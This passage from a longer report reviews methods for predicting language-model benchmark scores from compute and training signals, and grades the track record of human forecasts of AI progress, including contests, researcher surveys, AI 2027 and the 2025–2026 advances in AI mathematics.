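where Q is the accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. If we fit this formula to Ledger's first three scores, it gives about 13% for the model that scored 61%.

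The Apple researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict withheld runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. A more flexible formula with extra parameters did slightly worse, at 2.5 points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average error of the direct formula (percentage points) |
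|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5.6 |

Krajewski and colleagues also tried the two-step method on their data and found that it extrapolated less well, which they attributed to compounding errors from the two steps. Ge and colleagues had argued that scores can't be predicted directly from compute because the training data matter too much. These findings are compatible, because Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mixture and the ratio of training text to model size fixed. A second formula that allowed this ratio to vary missed withheld scores by 1.8 points on average.

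The direct formula cannot predict performance on a task that all the small models fail. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy.

### Looking beyond the average loss

Several researchers have tried to find a better proxy metric, a smoother measure that predicts the score people care about. Ge and colleagues gave each token in 550 test examples its own weight and adjusted the weights until the weighted loss matched benchmark scores. The predictions were typically off by around three percentage points on withheld results from larger models. Because the weights have to be learned from models whose scores are known, the method works best when the new model resembles them.

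Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read worked solutions to hard problems. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step when given the preceding ones. At each token the researchers recorded, for example, the probability the model assigned to the next token and whether that was the token it ranked most likely. They computed 80 measures from these records.

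They first used the measures to rank 18 existing models on six difficult benchmarks. They chose a combination of measures based on four of the benchmarks and tested it on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss (1 would be a perfect match). A developer can use such a ranking to choose between models, but not to predict whether the best one will solve 20% or 80% of the problems.

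Patel and colleagues also extrapolated scores from early in a training run to a point with 18 times as much compute. Their error was roughly half that of existing methods. Here too, the outcomes were already known but withheld. The method needs good solutions to learn from, which they got from strong AI models. For tasks that no AI can do yet, human experts would have to write the solutions.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do the extrapolating instead of looking for the right formula. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first 20% of a withheld run, including the loss on each token of a test text, it predicted scores on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. An S-shaped curve that predicts scores from loss had an error of 3.56 points,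 even though the researchers gave it the true future loss.

These errors look small partly because many of the scores barely change. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training runs gives an error of 3.9 points. The S-shaped curve reduced the error to only 3.6 points, and the neural network reduced it to 2.0. The network improved more on HellaSwag, where its error was 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for guessing the average. Hu and colleagues also used the network to produce 80% ranges, which were nearly calibrated, containing the true score 77.6% of the time.

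The network also worked on runs from other model families, including one with a different architecture. The fixed formulas had about four times as much error on those runs as on runs that differed from the training ones only in their random seed. But a developer has to pay for the first fifth of a run before the network can predict the rest.

### A warning partway through training

The moment when a model learns an ability can depend on the random seed, so *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tried to predict that moment separately for each training run. Howe studied the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which Baherwani and colleagues had seen appear abruptly in Pythia.

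Before a network can do this, it usually develops an attention head that looks at the previous token. Howe measured how strongly any first-layer head looked at the previous token and set an alarm to go off when the measure reached 0.10. In 30 small networks that differed only in their random seeds, the ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps earlier, which was about 15% of the training up to that point. A rule based on the training loss was just as good at ranking the runs by when the ability appeared, but it gave only 50 steps' warning, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened.

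To test for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn the ability, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm.

Howe then fixed the rule that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and only afterwards trained new networks to test it. The prediction was right in all 10 runs with wider networks and less repetition in the text, and in 9 out of 10 runs with a different artificial language. The 300-step window was narrow compared with the 1,750 steps over which the ability had appeared in the original runs.

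Other tests went badly. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful even without repetition, and predicted that it would cause false alarms. It did so in all ten networks that could not learn the ability. Before running the test, Howe had also specified a combined rule that required some early success at copying as well as the attention signal. This rule removed the false alarms.

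The 975-step gap was not constant either. It more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate or the number of examples per step. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm came about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance. To test this pattern on new runs, Howe turned it into a rule. The new rule predicts that the ability will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the time of the alarm. Howe tried it on five new networks with another learning rate, and all five fell within the range. But the range is much wider than before. If the alarm goes off at step 5,500, the rule allows anything from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, so these successes are less impressive than the earlier results.

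In Howe's earlier experiments with other kinds of networks, one signal seemed to predict an ability 34,200 steps in advance but then failed a preregistered test. It had mostly been picking up a change that the experimenter had made to the training, and it raised false alarms in networks that never learned the ability.

Howe stored each prediction with a time stamp in a public code repository, which is better than keeping a private note but weaker than registering the predictions with an independent organisation. The paper also states its limits. It covers one ability in very small networks, and researchers already knew which attention head to look for. For most abilities that worry people, nobody knows of such an early sign. AI companies also train only one copy of their largest model, and they can't check for false alarms on similar models that lack the ability, because they have none.

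### How far ahead, and under which training methods

Researchers have extrapolated furthest when small models already show some of what is being predicted. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss, which every model has, using models with a ten-thousandth of its compute. It used models with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict pass rates on problems that small models sometimes solved. Benchmark scores clearly above chance can realistically be predicted to within a few points over a sevenfold increase in compute, though mathematics is harder. For abilities that small models lack completely, which are the ones people would most like to be warned about, the best evidence is from Snell and colleagues, who predicted over a two- to fourfold increase. The studies define success differently, so this comparison is rough, but the order of the ranges makes sense.

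All of these distances depend on the developer training the larger model in much the same way as the smaller ones. In Ruan and colleagues' data, BLOOM, a public model from 2022, used about 17 times as much compute as Microsoft's later Phi-2, but scored 31% on MMLU while Phi-2 scored 58%. Phi-2's developers had relied heavily on synthetic text, written by other models, so a curve fitted to models like BLOOM could not have predicted its score.

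The same problem affects comparisons between models from one company. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%, but OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training data and had it reason step by step. Someone outside OpenAI who had used scaling trends to predict GPT-4 later wrote, in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, that the method's biggest limitation was that it ignored advances in algorithms.

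Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured how quickly such advances make a forecast out of date. They used thousands of public models that, after learning to predict text, had been trained further, for example to follow instructions or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models with a given amount of compute exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period, without using the later results, and then checked it on models from the next, usually three months later. They compared only models within the same range of compute, so they tested whether the boundary lasts over time, not whether it extends to larger models.

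The boundary held fairly well on four of the six benchmarks, which mainly cover knowledge and general reasoning. The share of later models below it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%, though an error of two points can mean that twice as many models beat the boundary as expected. Newer models kept exceeding the boundary on the hardest problems in MATH and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions.

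Zhang and colleagues also found a likely reason for the difference. Models score nearly as well on knowledge tests before the additional training as after it, so pretraining compute largely determines the result. The additional training greatly improves scores on mathematics and instruction-following, and developers are still finding ways to increase those gains. A forecast based on pretraining compute therefore omits the fastest-changing contribution to these scores.

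A developer can handle this by keeping the method fixed, or by running small experiments with the new method and fitting a new curve. The developer can then make sure the final model uses the method the forecast assumes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. An outsider trying to predict next year's best model doesn't know what method its developers will use, and they may not have invented it yet. For mathematics in particular, an outsider should treat a boundary fitted to today's models more as a minimum than as a best guess for what the same compute will achieve next year.

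## How accurate have people's forecasts of AI progress been?

Most people who forecast AI base their numbers on public scores and the recent pace of progress, because they have no series of small models to extrapolate from. Researchers have collected thousands of these forecasts since 2016, and many of the forecast dates have now passed.

### The first benchmark contests

The contest that Jacob Steinhardt organised on Hypermind in August 2021 covered MATH, MMLU and two computer vision benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people took part, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. The table compares their combined forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the best scores on that date.

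| Benchmark | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four questions are unrelated, a forecaster with calibrated intervals has only about a 5% chance of missing two or more. The forecasters slightly overestimated performance on the altered pictures.

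AI researchers might have done worse, but hardly any of them had recorded their predictions. In *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 review for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper found no advance predictions by researchers except Steinhardt's. In 2021, Steinhardt was startled that the Hypermind forecasters expected MATH scores above 50% as early as 2025.

Researchers did better the following year, when more of them made formal forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt ranks several groups by how well they forecast AI performance on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Steinhardt tied for first with the crowd on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Two groups from a 2022 tournament came next, first the AI experts and then the *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events. Hypermind came last. The tournament had asked about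 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so Steinhardt had to compare its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus instead of with results.

### The persuasion tournament

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the benchmark results that occurred.

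| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The average surprisal was 3.2 bits for the superforecasters and 1.8 bits for the experts. When a fourth outcome is included, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

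The superforecasters forecast poorly partly because they missed recent news. In the first round, their 95th percentile forecast for the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%, although Google's Minerva model had just reached 50.3%. The experts may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva in time.

Both groups overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon removal, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did, and the superforecasters expected 32 times as much.

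Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Such rules work well for slow-moving quantities and unlikely events, which many of the questions were about. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians were no more accurate than the trend rule.

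Discussion may have made one forecast worse. The experts and the superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost between about $100 million and $180 million. A reader of the tournament's report noticed that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. Cotra and Piper thought the final figures were absurdly low and expected a run to cost over $1 billion by 2025.

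### Asking AI researchers for dates

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked leading machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 narrow milestones, such as folding laundry. The survey also included several questions about human-level AI, and 352 researchers responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares them with those of the group's later surveys. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

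| Survey | Respondents | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Nobody can check these dates yet, but there is good reason not to take them too literally. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates in the last two columns should be close together, yet they are at least about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

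Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, some researchers estimated when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better than people, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others estimated the probability of this happening by fixed dates, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

The single date also depends on how analysts combine the answers, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* They have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then merge the curves. Even if each person gave only one year, analysts would have to choose which average to use. If three researchers said 2035, 2045 and 2120, their median would be 2045 but their mean would be 2067.

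A separate survey of 524 researchers in 2019 showed that forecasts for particular milestones don't always move together with forecasts for human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the survey also re-questioned people who had answered in 2016, and that their combined date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the 2019 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey.

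### Were the researchers right about the milestones?

Many of the forecasts for narrow milestones can be graded. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the list in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and was impressed by the 2016 group. By his count, they had dated six milestones too early and six too late, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals. That was Angry Birds, a video game at which they had been confident AI would by then have beaten the best humans. According to Planned Obsolescence, robots and game-playing programs had advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, while AI had improved faster at language and programming.

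The 2022 group looks much worse, with nine milestones arriving before the researchers' median dates and none after. But no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded the list in 2023, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024.

The researchers' intervals provide a fairer test. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. AI had reached three of the nine before the survey began. For example, the researchers expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019. Grace had kept such questions to make the surveys comparable, and they may have confused respondents.

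Excluding those three leaves 29 milestones, and at least five of them arrived within about a year, even though the researchers had given each less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect only about three of the 29 ever to come that early. The researchers did badly, but much of that was due to ChatGPT. It came out three months after the survey and reached five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years, so those five are closer to one large surprise than to five independent ones.

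Alexander also suspects that the 2016 group was lucky. If people say "six years away" whenever a task seems fairly hard, they will name 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then manages the task in 2023, the 2016 forecast will look much more accurate, even though the same habit produced both. In the real surveys, the median date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, so researchers seem to have been about halfway between this habit and sticking to a date.

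Forecasts on Metaculus have also been unsteady. On one question about general AI, the crowd's predicted date fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, then rose by about 15 years, and dropped sharply in April 2022. Many commenters attributed that drop to Google's PaLM, though some of them said PaLM's results had been predictable.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 participants, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. The group was unusual. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years.

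| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
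| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales expressed as a yearly figure.)

Epoch AI described the benchmark forecasts as mostly good, with Cybench the one exception. But its analysis used a best OSWorld score of 66.3%, which was later corrected to 72.6%. The correction doubled the OSWorld forecast's error, so the forecasts for two of the five benchmarks were clearly too low. The close match on RE-Bench was also a little lucky, because the final score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

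Several participants explained their Cybench forecasts by saying that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores, because skill at hacking would invite scrutiny. Some who overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score argued that companies were training hard for the benchmark and that scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thought these were good arguments and couldn't say why the score had stopped at 81%. It thought flawed questions were probably not the cause, since different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

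The participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its own models. They gave a 60% chance to a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, though three questions are too few to show much. Participants had doubted that models could give useful help with such weapons to people with only basic training. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could grade it.)

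Participants' largest error was underestimating revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's sales from August. By the end of 2024, the companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

Cotra came third in this contest. In January 2026 she published new forecasts for the year. Among other things, she predicted the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reports that this forecast looked clearly too low by early March.

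### The expert panel and the company leaders

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts from a survey that repeatedly asks the same people about AI. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the share at the time of the survey. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts are far below what the leaders of AI companies predict.

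The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts with what happened. The table draws on Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contest problems) | averages well below 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
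| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters only) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. Experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd says that what the leaders expected in six months happened in six to 18. But 18 months instead of six is a large miss, so "a little" understates the error. The leaders also didn't answer the panel's questions, so Todd is comparing their public statements with other people's numerical forecasts.

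Todd's forecasts were higher than most but usually still too low. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, though on a steady exponential trend it takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. Most forecasters on the panel correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

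Wording has also caused problems in reporting forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* originally said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outdo any software engineer and write prize-worthy novels. A reader checked the questionnaire and objected that the experts had not been asked for a plain probability, and the organisers corrected the summary.

### How fast is reality moving compared with AI 2027?

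In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. They included many numbers so that people could check the story against events. Ten months later, two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had more data and raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90%.

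The basic idea of the measure is

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time it really takes.

In the scenario, for instance, a leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so progress on this measure was roughly a third as fast as predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified also lagged, with a best actual score of 74.5% by mid-2025, whereas in the scenario they rise from 72% to 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

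Lifland and Kokotajlo had to average measures that have little in common to get a single figure, and that figure depends heavily on how they average. If four benchmark predictions are exactly on pace (100%) and one prediction about company values is at 30%, averaging the two categories gives 65%, but averaging the five predictions gives 86%. In the real data, averages over categories ranged from 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain why they prefer to average over categories, but they are grading their own work, so both kinds of average are worth looking at.

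Another problem with one of the inputs is that the graph of task lengths published with the scenario contained an error. Real progress is at 66% of the pace of the published curve, but at 104% of the pace of a typical curve from the underlying model. The model dates from April 2025, so nobody built it to fit the later results. But forecasters who want credit for the correct curve have to explain why they published a different one.

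The scenario covers about 33 months, from publication to the end of 2027. At 65% of its pace, the same events would take until mid-2029, and at 75%, until about the end of 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, which is a poor guide to the later part of the scenario, in which AI speeds up AI research. The pace could rise if AI starts doing more of the research, or fall if companies run short of computing power.

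Progress at less than 100% of the pace in AI 2027 doesn't mean that its authors were wrong by the same amount. They described 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median was somewhat later. They therefore expected progress to be slower than in the scenario more often than not, and a pace of 65% or 75% may be close to what they believed.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues were themselves surprised by how much AI was speeding up progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even their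 most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance, a surprisal of at least 4.6 bits.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors on the update all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%. But METR's figure is an estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and the model would have had a much smaller speed-up to account for. Forecasters rarely say how improbable their own model had made a result, and this revision is much easier to judge than most because these forecasters did.

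### Forecasts that came too early

People who collect bold public statements about AI find a very different record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of eleven, and only one had come true, the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal in mathematics. The other four expected too much too soon:

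- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Hinton's, Amodei's and Altman's forecasts were about work, which depends on more than what a model can do. A hospital could have a program that reads scans well and still need radiologists to examine patients, take responsibility for the diagnosis or deal with unusual cases. So we can't tell from the failure of Hinton's forecast how much he misjudged image recognition and how much he misjudged hospitals. Musk's forecast was about ability alone, so its failure can't be explained by the other things that work depends on.

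The grades also depend on how strictly one reads the predictions. "Join the workforce" could mean that a few companies use agents for real work or that agents replace a noticeable number of employees. AI Forecast Ledger counted Altman's statement as a miss. For the same year, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own prediction that AIs would "function more like employees" fairly accurate, citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's programming agent. Similarly, 90% of code could mean 90% of the code at Anthropic or of all the code in the world. Written resolution criteria would have prevented these disputes.

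Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mixes successes with forecasts of this kind. He wrote it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and people have since checked it claim by claim. Nardo (2026) reports in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that most of the technical claims held up. As Kokotajlo predicted, language models became chatbots, then wrote notes to themselves while reasoning, then worked as agents and in teams. He was also about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024.

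Most of the political and cultural predictions failed. Kokotajlo had expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet split by ideology. *AI 2027* has a similar weakness, because it had China combining its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but the companies still compete with one another. Nardo thinks failures like these will matter more over time, because politics will increasingly decide what happens with AI and forecasters have no trend line to extrapolate for politics.

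### Optimism and skill

The errors in these records run in different directions largely because people collected the forecasts in different ways. Benchmark contests tend to show people underestimating progress, because they usually ask about tests that current models fail, which leaves plenty of room for scores to rise, and because companies often train their models to do well on popular tests. Lists of prominent predictions tend to show people overestimating progress, because dramatic forecasts get noticed. Neither kind of record is enough on its own to show whether forecasters generally expect too little progress or too much.

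Accuracy has also varied with the kind of question. Forecasts of benchmark scores were far too low in 2022 but closer in 2025, when some were too high and others too low. Revenue forecasts have almost always been too low, even those from people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years. Forecasts about public opinion and politics have tended to be too high. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less well partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from.

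Forecasters' apparent accuracy depends partly on how much progress they generally expect. When AI advances faster than most forecasts predicted, the group that expects the most progress will tend to look best, whether or not it understands AI any better. This could explain why company leaders seem more accurate than AI experts, and AI experts more accurate than superforecasters. A slow period would reverse that ranking. A skilled group should also be able to tell which abilities will arrive first, but the evidence that forecasters can do this is weak. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 researchers expected milestones and the order in which AI reached them.

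In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate overall. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. In the persuasion tournament, the most accurate short-run forecasters held no distinctive view about the risk of human extinction, so short-run accuracy is little help in deciding whom to believe about the next few decades.

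It is harder to tell whether forecasters are overconfident, because many published records give only medians. Where people stated ranges, too many results fell outside them, including two of Steinhardt's four benchmarks and the early milestones in the 2022 survey. Todd's formal forecasts did somewhat better, with three results inside the stated ranges and two above them. But these outcomes aren't independent. One unexpectedly good model can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks, bring several milestones forward and increase its maker's revenue, so a dozen misses in one year may all come from a single mistake.

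## Did anyone foresee how fast AI would advance in mathematics?

Mathematics is a good test of AI forecasts because people have made many forecasts about it since 2021, and results such as medals and checked proofs are hard to dispute. The early forecasts, such as the Hypermind crowd's for the MATH benchmark, were far too low.

### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

| Date | Result |
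|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI systems reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| December 2025 | The best score on FrontierMath is 40.7%, up from 2% in late 2024 |
| Earlier in 2026 | AI solves some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's AI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and the best FrontierMath score reaches 94% |
| October 2026 | AI proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI releases 377 other results |
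| November 2026 | A mathematician working with Anthropic's AI proves the Riemann hypothesis |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which high-school students attempt six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who said the company's model worked under the same rules, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

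The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that OpenAI's system solved it in 88 hours.

The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 160 years, according to Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification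 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code within a day, confirmed that it proves the right statement, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers.

A month earlier, AI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already worked through that proof.

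Some of these results involved much more human help than others. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. This difference matters for grading forecasts, because some were about AI solving a problem and others were about AI helping to solve one.

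### The Olympiad bet

After their debate about smooth trends, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found that they disagreed about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could get a gold medal within the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

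They bet credibility instead of money and measured it in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain the difference between their surprisals,

log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit,

and if none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. The stakes are lopsided because both men expected AI to fail, so a failure would have said little about which of them to trust.

Christiano first wrote that someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him after he lost one bit. When a commenter objected, Christiano agreed that this was too strong as a recommendation, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the Olympiad.

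He also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in what AI can do, from 30% to 50%. By Bayes' rule, the second change means he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely with a hard takeoff coming as without one. But he didn't think the bet tested their disagreement about extrapolating trends, because there was practically no trend to extrapolate. Astral Codex Ten likewise advised readers to update only "a little" towards Yudkowsky if he won.

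After the July 2025 results, people still had to settle exactly what the bet had covered. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, but Christiano explained on the page of a related betting market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had meant an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the resolution.

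Yudkowsky won the bet, although he had thought he had an 84% chance of losing. Christiano did better with his companion forecast, in which he gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem under the same conditions. The systems that reached gold in 2025 solved five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest under his rule.

Others also recorded forecasts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how likely participants in its persuasion tournament considered gold by July 2025, and the comments under Christiano's post contain several more estimates.

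| Forecaster, 2022 | Probability of gold | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| A commenter | 30% | 1.7 bits |
| The betting market, after one trader had pushed it down from 58% | 40% | 1.3 bits |

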